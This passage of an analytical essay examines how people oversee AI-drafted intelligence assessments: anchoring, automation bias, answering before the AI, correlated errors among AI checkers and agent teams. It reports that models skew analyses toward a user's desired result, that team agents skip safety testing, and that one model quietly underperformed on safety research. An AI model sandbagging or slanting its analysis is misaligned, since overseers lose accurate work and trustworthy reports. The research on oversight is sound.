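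Both explanations may be right, since adjustment seems to fit best when people come up with the starting number themselves, and selective recall when somebody else supplies it. More time and effort should help someone who stops adjusting too soon, but could just add confidence if that person remembers only one side of the evidence. If selective recall is the cause, an AI system's draft may be especially hard to resist, because it supplies evidence for the number along with the number itself.

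In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether expertise protects people from being swayed by an arbitrary number. In one experiment, German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and set the prosecutor's demand in months by throwing two dice, which were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who threw a 9 proposed a sentence of about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 proposed about five, although they all knew that the demand came from the dice. Experience did not reduce the effect. In another experiment, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one, as the selective-recall account predicts.

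Other researchers have found anchoring many times, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most robust findings about human decisions. But the sentencing experiments used dice throws, which contain no information about the case, and an AI system's estimate usually contains some. An officer who moves from 30 towards 80 may be sensibly learning from a good adviser, so those experiments can't show how much of that movement is a mistake.

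When people see the number also matters. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw an anchor either before or after reading background information, then made an estimate. On average, their estimates moved 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor first, and 68 per cent when they saw it afterwards. Reading the evidence first therefore reduced the anchor's influence but did not eliminate it. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the effect size in the paper is smaller than these averages imply.

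The best-known remedy is to "consider the opposite". Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried it in 2000 by taking a used car to German car experts and suggesting a price that was either high or low. They asked half of the experts to give reasons against that price before valuing the car. This cut the gap between the high and low groups' valuations by about two thirds. The officer could likewise list reasons why 80 per cent might be wrong before settling on a final estimate.

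This remedy has limits. The car experts could see the car and knew what makes one cheap, whereas an overseer who has only the AI system's draft may not know any good counter-arguments. The researchers had also chosen extreme prices, so arguing against them was bound to move people's estimates in the right direction. If the AI system's 80 per cent is correct, arguing against it could make the officer less accurate.

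### Agreement, accuracy and alternatives

Studies of AI advice often use the word "reliance" for different things. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer matches the AI system's. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, this includes cases in which the person would have given that answer anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and count how often people switch. When the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

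Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If the officer starts at 30, sees the AI system's answer of 80 and finishes at 65, the weight given to that answer is 35/50, or 0.7. That makes sense if the system has a much better record than the officer, but not if it has misread the photographs.

To find out whether AI advice helps, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because average accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

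Neither agreement nor accuracy shows how many distinct explanations a person considered. The officer could reject the AI system's figure, settle on 40 per cent, and still never think of a bluff. The number of explanations considered is the most relevant outcome for competing analysis, and researchers have measured it least.

### When the advice is wrong

One of the clearest early experiments was Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the readers would trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives these results:

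| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares these results with those for correct suggestions, which may have improved accuracy, so it probably overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with having no AI.

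A later mammography study suggests how this happens. The median reader found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent of those the AI had failed to flag, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. The AI's answer therefore affected their search for evidence as well as their final judgment.

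Language models give reasons as well as ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

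The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained the errors averaged 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors must have lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected.

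All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't make them immune, but we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group working without AI. In an earlier study that did measure accuracy without AI, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from that baseline to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations of the predictions raised it only to 63.9 per cent, not a significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

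An overseer of intelligence may be more vulnerable than these doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. A judgment about a foreign army's intentions is harder to check than a diagnosis. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier work in which people anchored on AI more when they had little time.

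Survey experiments on national security have had more mixed results. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little were most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This is a concern for agencies that are giving all staff an AI assistant and a short course, since many of those staff will know a little about AI.

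Military education might help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found them less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public sample had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used language models. The cadets were also answering a survey of about 12 minutes rather than deciding whether to fire.

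People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without AI-generated assessments. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the AI. But physicians who ignored the assessments would also have written similar notes, and the comparison doesn't show what happened when an assessment was wrong.

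### Answering before the AI does

Supporters of independent estimates want the overseer to commit to one before seeing the AI system's, and several experiments have compared the two orders.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI system's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. The first group agreed with the AI on 91 per cent of findings, compared with 89 per cent for the second. When the AI flagged a problem, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the second. The difference was much smaller for critical findings, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

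The people who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's advice, or about 5 per cent of those on which they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were, so in many of these disagreements they were wrong to keep their own answer. A person's own first answer can evidently be an anchor too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants that starts with an independent estimate, but leaves open whether this step reduces harmful reliance on the AI or entrenches a wrong human answer.

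People also used late advice less in a very different task. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched game-show contestants talk and predicted whether they would cooperate or betray each other. Algorithms were much better at this than people. Yet participants relied significantly more on the algorithm's warnings when they saw them before the video than after it.

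*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest physician trial comparing the use of a language model before and after clinicians give their own answers. Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could also show where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's.

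Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI came second and 85 per cent when it came first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, and this difference was statistically significant. When the AI came second, clinicians' scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

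These results favour reading the AI's answer first, but the trial's conditions suited that order. The researchers inserted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so clinicians could improve by relying on it. The researchers describe the trial as exploratory.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result. Physicians diagnosed most accurately when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, less accurately when it came with the clinical information, and least accurately when they had no advice. Those who answered first were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The physicians had to think aloud throughout, which may have made them engage with the AI's reasons instead of just defending their first answer. The comparison of the two analyses in Everett and colleagues' study may have encouraged similar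 thinking in both groups and so reduced the effect of the order.

The experiment that best separates good advice from bad is by Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. It involved 240 trainee teachers in China, not doctors. They read classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. For half of the situations, the AI recommendation contained a plausible mistake. The table below compares Yan's results with those of Fogliato and colleagues, whose figures cover only the findings on which radiologists were most likely to agree:

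| Study | AI's advice | Correct when the AI went first | Correct when the person went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Right | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Yan | Right | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Yan | Wrong | 37.3% | 53.5% |

When the advice was wrong, trainees who answered before reading it copied the misleading recommendation completely in 26 per cent of their final answers, compared with 47 per cent for those who read it first. Trainees who answered first and then saw bad advice did about as well as a third group that had no AI, while those who read the bad advice first did worse than that group.

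Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance, and the same panel of experts approved both the correct answers and the misleading recommendations. Trainee teachers may also have weaker views than experienced officers. Still, this is the most direct evidence that committing to an answer protects people from bad advice.

Answering first doesn't completely protect people from being misled by an AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease before seeing an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Afterwards, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

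When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Some physicians may have judged the sources supportive because the answer had already persuaded them, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Still, asking whether a source supports the AI's answer is too weak a test, because the source may support competing answers just as well.

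### When independence lowers average accuracy

An overseer who answers first will probably catch more of the AI system's mistakes but also reject more of its correct advice. The effect on average accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong:

Change in accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is wrong × points gained there) − (share where it is right × points lost there)

In *Who Goes First?*, answering first raised people's accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. Answering first would therefore raise average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. In Yan's experiment the gain was 16.2 points and the loss was 1, so answering first would be better if the AI were wrong more than about 6 per cent of the time. That threshold is very uncertain because the 1-point loss could be due to chance. With the largest loss in Yan's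 confidence interval, the threshold would be about 43 per cent. With no loss, answering first would not lower average accuracy, however often the AI was wrong.

Average accuracy counts every error equally, even if some are more serious than others. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 assessments a year and its AI system is wrong about 50 of them. With the differences from the X-ray study, answering first would prevent 2 of those 50 errors and add 19 among the other 950 assessments. That is worthwhile only if each prevented error is at least nine or ten times as serious as each added one. With Yan's differences, answering first would prevent about 8 errors and add 9 or 10, so the prevented errors would need to be only slightly more serious than the added ones.

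For routine sorting of satellite pictures, an agency could reasonably prefer the method with the higher average accuracy. Average accuracy is a weaker guide when a single false report could lead one country to board another's ship, and the few cases in which an otherwise reliable system is wrong may well include the unusual situations that matter most. People may also become less likely to notice these errors as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So a low error rate is not by itself a reason to stop asking for independent judgments.

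*Timing of Algorithmic Advice* found much the same trade-off in two laboratory experiments with teams. Teams generally predicted better when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into working out together how the parts of the problem were related, and early advice made their predictions worse when the algorithm was poor.

The trade-off arises partly from people's reluctance to revise their first answer, so it can change. An officer who writes down an estimate of 30 per cent and then takes the AI system's reasons seriously could catch its errors and still benefit when it is right. The physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* seem to have done this, so how people compare the two answers may matter as much as which answer came first.

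### Keeping other explanations in view

None of these trials counted how many distinct explanations people considered after reading an AI system's answer. The trainee teachers chose from fixed options, and the radiologists had a fixed list of findings. Everett and colleagues gave credit for plausible diagnoses but didn't count how many of them the AI had not suggested.

There is some indirect evidence that seeing an AI's answer first makes people's judgments more alike. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed more with each other, as well as with the AI. They scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for those who answered first, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference is small, but it suggests that three officers who have all read the same draft will bring less variety to a meeting than three who haven't.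 *Large language models in emergency medicine education* also warns, based on other people's studies, that language models can improve diagnoses in the short term while leading people to generate fewer hypotheses of their own.

But an AI system can also suggest explanations the overseer has missed. Everett and colleagues designed theirs to offer five possible diagnoses when clinicians needed only three. A trainee doctor in the German interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described using a language model to look for diagnoses not yet considered: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Several trainees said they worked out their own list first, then compared it with the model's. The officer could do the same with the columns of an AI system's matrix.

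The officer should not show the AI system their list beforehand, because the system can anchor on it too. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of their cases after the trial. When the AI analysed a case first, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time. When it had already seen the clinician's answer, this rose to 48 per cent, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Clinicians could easily have mistaken this repetition for confirmation. The officer should therefore give the AI system the reports but not the estimate, and start a new session if the estimate has already come up.

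Software can enforce this order by hiding the AI system's answer until the person has recorded one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people ask for the advice or wait for it to load. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than showing people explanations did. But people tended to prefer the designs that helped them least, and the benefit was greatest for those who already enjoy thinking hard. If an agency lets staff choose their own settings, those who most need the delay may therefore be the most likely to switch it off.

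Hiding the AI's answer also can't make people think of a new explanation. To look for one, the officer could adapt "consider the opposite" by asking what else would produce the same reports, as well as why 80 per cent might be too high. An experiment on ACH that left the true explanation out of some AI drafts could also test whether asking this helps.

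## Whether AI challengers fail independently

An officer who can't think of another explanation for the forty trucks can ask a second AI system for one. This helps only if that system's answer includes something the drafting system left out. If the drafting system predicted an attack because most of its training text about trucks near borders concerns invasions, a challenger trained on much the same text may predict one too.

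### Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent

Suppose an agency runs two AI checkers on 1,000 assessments that each contain a serious error, and each checker misses 10 per cent of serious errors. The first misses 100. If the checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 90 of those 100, and 10 errors (1 per cent) reach the overseer. If the second instead misses 60 of those 100, then 60 errors (6 per cent) reach the overseer, even though each checker still misses only 10 per cent overall.

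The overlap depends on the correlation between the checkers' misses. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation, then:

Share of one checker's misses that the other also misses = m + r × (1 − m)

With m at 10 per cent, this gives:

| Correlation between misses (r) | Of 100 errors one checker misses, the other also misses | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% |
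| 0.2 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 4.6% |
| 0.56 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 8.2% |

An agency that tests each checker separately will find that each catches 90 per cent of errors, but it may never learn how often both miss the same error, and therefore which row of the table applies.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. (The 60 per cent in the example instead measures the share of errors that both checkers miss.) More accurate models' errors were more alike.

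In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models, even between models from different developers. They also asked AI judges to mark answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41. An AI challenger that reviews another system's draft is in much the same position as these judges.

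Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors still overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known answer. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, with an uncertainty range of 0.42 to 0.68. The central estimate happens to match the 60 per cent overlap in the two-checker example.

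Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions about world events to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The models were old, from the time of GPT-4o, and the measure exaggerates the problem because good forecasts can miss together. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, both are 70 points out, although neither made a mistake. More worrying for an overseer, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If the question is whether an army will attack, three systems may all give a high figure partly because they share this bias.

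Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. Some of the difference must be luck, since at least one model in a large pool will usually guess the right option. But questions about foreign armies also come without options, so if nobody has listed a bluff as a possible explanation, every model may overlook it.

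Adding more challengers also helps less than the correlation between pairs of challengers suggests. On a mathematics test, all 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of problems, more than twice the rate expected from the pairwise correlations.

### Whether a different developer's model helps

Using a different model helps a good deal. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In the two-checker example, that drop in correlation would raise the errors caught from 18 to 52 of the 100 that the other checker missed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a similar drop for numerical estimates, from 0.91 to 0.59.

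Using a different developer's model adds little to this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the difference with nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one statement followed from another. The table shows average correlations between different models' errors:

| Study and task | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, whether a statement follows | 0.44 | 0.39 |
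| Hossain and colleagues, the better of two responses | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen, hard multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Chen, a mixture of easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Even the largest of these differences would mean catching only about 6 more of the 100 errors. Kim and colleagues likewise found that sharing a developer raised the rate at which models chose the same wrong answer by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The differences may be small because developers use much of the same training text and similar methods, though none of these studies established the cause. Models sold under different brands may even be the same system. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

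Rewording the instructions seems to help even less. Kohli tried new wording and a different order of options, and the correlation barely changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which compared programs written by 12 models, also found that prompting strategy had a negligible effect on whether the programs failed together.

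Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, when they paired leading models with small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This looks like the answer, but a model can have uncorrelated errors simply because it often guesses. The leading models in this comparison were right 89 per cent of the time on average, and the small ones 66 per cent. In 1,000 choices, a leading model would therefore make about 110 errors, and the averages imply roughly these results for different challengers:

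| Challenger | Errors caught, of 110 | Right answers wrongly disputed, of 890 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another developer | 57 | 57 |
| Small open-weight model | 62 | 292 |
| Coin toss | 55 | 445 |

The small model catches slightly more errors than the leading one, but an overseer would have to investigate about 350 objections to find them. An agency therefore needs to know a challenger's accuracy as well as its independence.

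### Telling an AI to argue a side

An agency could also instruct the challenger to disagree, but Allen and Peterson (2026) show in *Intelligence Without Integrity* why this is risky. In every prompt, they gave 14 models the same invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. They had built in price rises in three of the six departments, averaging about 4 per cent across all six by the end of the period. Some prompts neutrally asked the model to determine the effect, while others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or the reverse. The researchers ran most models 30 times on each prompt.

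The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt were often the most easily swayed by the result the user wanted. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show that prices hadn't risen. The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several defensible ways to analyse the data, and infer what the user wants, has more ways to reach the desired result.

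This is one kind of task, and developers have since released newer models. A user who writes "I want to show" may also be asking for a one-sided case, so the model is arguably following instructions. But an agency also asks an AI devil's advocate for a one-sided case.

Because a challenger ordered to argue for a road project will always do so, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the officer no evidence either way. Its estimates are also suspect, because the order may have influenced the analysis behind them. The officer can still use any specific, checkable fact it provides, such as the report about cement or the name of a construction firm.

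To get a probability, the officer should ask the model a neutral question in a new session. Comparing that answer with the ones the model gives when arguing each side is a rough test of how much the evidence limits its estimates. If the neutral estimate is 70 per cent and the estimates from arguing each side are 60 and 80, the evidence seems to limit them considerably. If those two are 15 and 95, either the evidence is weak or the model's estimates change too easily with the side it is told to argue for the neutral one to be of much use.

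Different models can also make the same error because they are swayed by the wording of a request. If a manager's request says the ambassador is worried about an attack, and the agency passes that wording to both the drafting system and the challenger, both may lean towards predicting an attack even if they have nothing else in common.

### Why AI agents in teams check less

So far the challenger has at least tried to check the whole assessment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working in a team often don't try to. In the main experiment, AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.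 Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Capability didn't reliably predict the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

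The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own parts. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but a smaller share of the gap in the news task.

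Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

- giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, or having the manager review everything, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
- requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager

A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The lead restored the testing and fixing. The specification didn't lead the agents to test more, so it seems to have worked by making them more cautious in their own parts.

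The experiments tested only Claude models building software, which is different from judging a foreign army's intentions. But an agency could easily create a similar division of labour, with one agent summarising reports, another rating them, a third drafting the judgment and a fourth criticising it. The critic might check that the draft matches the summaries and never open the original reports. It would be safer to make one agent, or preferably a person, responsible for the whole conclusion, with access to all the evidence and the power to change the draft. An agent in that role would have its own blind spots, so it should probably run on a different model from the one that wrote the draft, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams that combine different models.

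An overseer also cannot assume that a challenger is performing as well as it can, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### What a partly independent challenger is worth

Supporters of AI challengers can reply that an imperfect check is still useful. Even with a 60 per cent overlap, the second checker in the example catches 40 of the 100 errors that would otherwise have reached the overseer, and it does so in minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

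Voting doesn't always work so well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14 per cent of the questions. Chen found a similar gap in mathematics, where the best model was right on 84 per cent of questions and at least one model was right on 95 per cent. On another set of questions, he tried several automatic ways of choosing which model to trust, and they recovered almost none of the possible gain. A person who can go back to the evidence might do better, though neither study tested this.

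Overseers should therefore use disagreement between models to decide what to check, rather than treating their answers as votes. In the comparison of leading models above, two models from different developers would disagree on about 114 of 1,000 choices. The drafting model would be wrong in half of those, compared with 11 per cent overall, so disagreement is a strong reason to look again. Agreement is only mild reassurance, because the drafting model would still be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. Even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

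The other reply is that people share blind spots too, especially analysts who trained in one agency and read the same reports. The agencies' shared presumption about Iraq in 2002 is an example. Kohli estimated that ten human judgments were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI models on the same tasks. The people were crowd workers, and analysts in one office probably overlap more. An AI challenger may therefore not be much less independent than a colleague at the next desk, and it is probably worth having when there would otherwise be no challenger.

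A human reviewer's errors may also overlap with the AI's. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases varied by topic in much the same way as the models', perhaps because models learn from what people write. This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only five topics. The human forecasters' combined predictions were also much more accurate than any of the models'.

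An agency can measure this overlap. It could collect past assessments with known errors, find 100 of those errors that its drafting model misses, and count how many a challenger also misses. If the challenger misses 60, the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Giving the same 100 to human reviewers would show whether they catch more. The agency should also include sound assessments, to find out how often each challenger objects without good reason, and repeat the test whenever a model changes. The test can include only errors that somebody eventually found, so it will probably underestimate how many errors everyone misses.

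## Time and skill to produce alternatives

Even if human reviewers catch errors that AI challengers miss, they can review only a limited number of assessments a day. Suppose an AI system issues 200 assessments a day, and an agency has ten analysts who each need four hours to form an independent reading of each one. In an eight-hour day they can cover 20 assessments, or 10 per cent. The agency would need 100 analysts to cover them all, and 200 if the system's output doubled.

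Suppose one kind of error recurs in ten of the day's assessments, perhaps because the system misdates pictures from one satellite. If each assessment has a 10 per cent chance of selection, the chance that the analysts examine none of the ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so they examine at least one about 65 per cent of the time. If they notice the error in only half of the faulty assessments they examine, the chance of catching it at least once falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

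These odds improve if the same error recurs. With a 40 per cent chance of catching it each day, the analysts have a 92 per cent chance of catching it within five days. By the end of the fifth day, the system will have issued 50 faulty assessments, of which the analysts will have read about five. If an error occurs only once, there is a 10 per cent chance that an analyst will read it. Random sampling therefore works well for finding a recurring fault in the system, but it is unlikely to stop a particular false report, such as the one about the Chinese ship.

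None of the four approaches can give all 200 assessments a thorough second reading, but some can cover far more than others. The times in this table are guesses, and the last column assumes that the ten analysts do nothing else.

| Approach | Staff time per assessment | Assessments covered in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate who builds a serious case | 2 days | 5 |
| ACH matrix that an analyst fills in | 4 hours | 20 |
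| AI-written alternative that a person compares with the draft | 20 minutes | All 200 |
| Written estimate before seeing the AI system's answer | 10 minutes | All 200, twice |

The faster methods can cover more judgments partly because they examine each one less thoroughly. In ten minutes the officer can look at the pictures of the forty trucks and write "attack, 30 per cent", but doesn't have time to discover that four of the reports came from a single informant. Having AI write the alternative also saves time, but it may overlook the same things as the draft.

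The agency could combine a quick method with a slow one. Ten-minute estimates for all 200 assessments would take about 33 of the 80 staff hours available, leaving time for 11 full readings. The analysts could use those for the assessments where their estimates differ most from the AI system's. Written estimates are therefore probably the best approach for high volume, although nobody seems to have tested whether ten-minute estimates are good enough to pick out the right cases. The readers in Stastny and Lehner's study, who made estimates before opening each report, did about as well as the prediction market, which is mildly encouraging.

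### Checking proofs and checking intentions

Some claims take much less time to check than others. Software can quickly compare a draft's quotations and dates with their sources.

Mathematics is the extreme case. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that an OpenAI system's new mathematical results came with proofs that others could check independently. When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can confirm that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Once they have, they don't need a rival proof, however quickly the AI produced the original.

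No program can do this for the claim that a neighbouring army intends to attack. Waiting to see what happens is not a perfect test either, since a general who planned an attack may call it off. The officer can break the assessment into smaller claims and check those quickly, but inferring the general's intentions from them takes judgment, and a second reading is most useful for that step.

Taylor, who heads the company Axiomatic AI, warns of a growing "verification asymmetry", in which AI capabilities increase faster than the ability to check them. Taylor proposes public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Such tools could expose a contradiction in an intelligence assessment, but they can't supply missing facts about what a foreign leader wants.

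AI systems seem to do better on tasks whose results are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for the gap is that it is much easier to train a model by rewarding success when a program can check whether the model succeeded.

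These tests involved AI research and philosophy, not intelligence analysis, and newer models may do better. Still, they suggest that an agency shouldn't assume a system is good at judging intentions just because it has an excellent record in mathematics or coding. The agency can have software check most of the quotations and dates, and save its analysts' time for the judgments that software can't check.

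### Which assessments should people read?

According to The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the speed of relevance*, the main constraint on intelligence is now setting priorities and applying judgment in time to matter, rather than collecting or analysing information. An agency with 20 readings a day to allocate has this problem.

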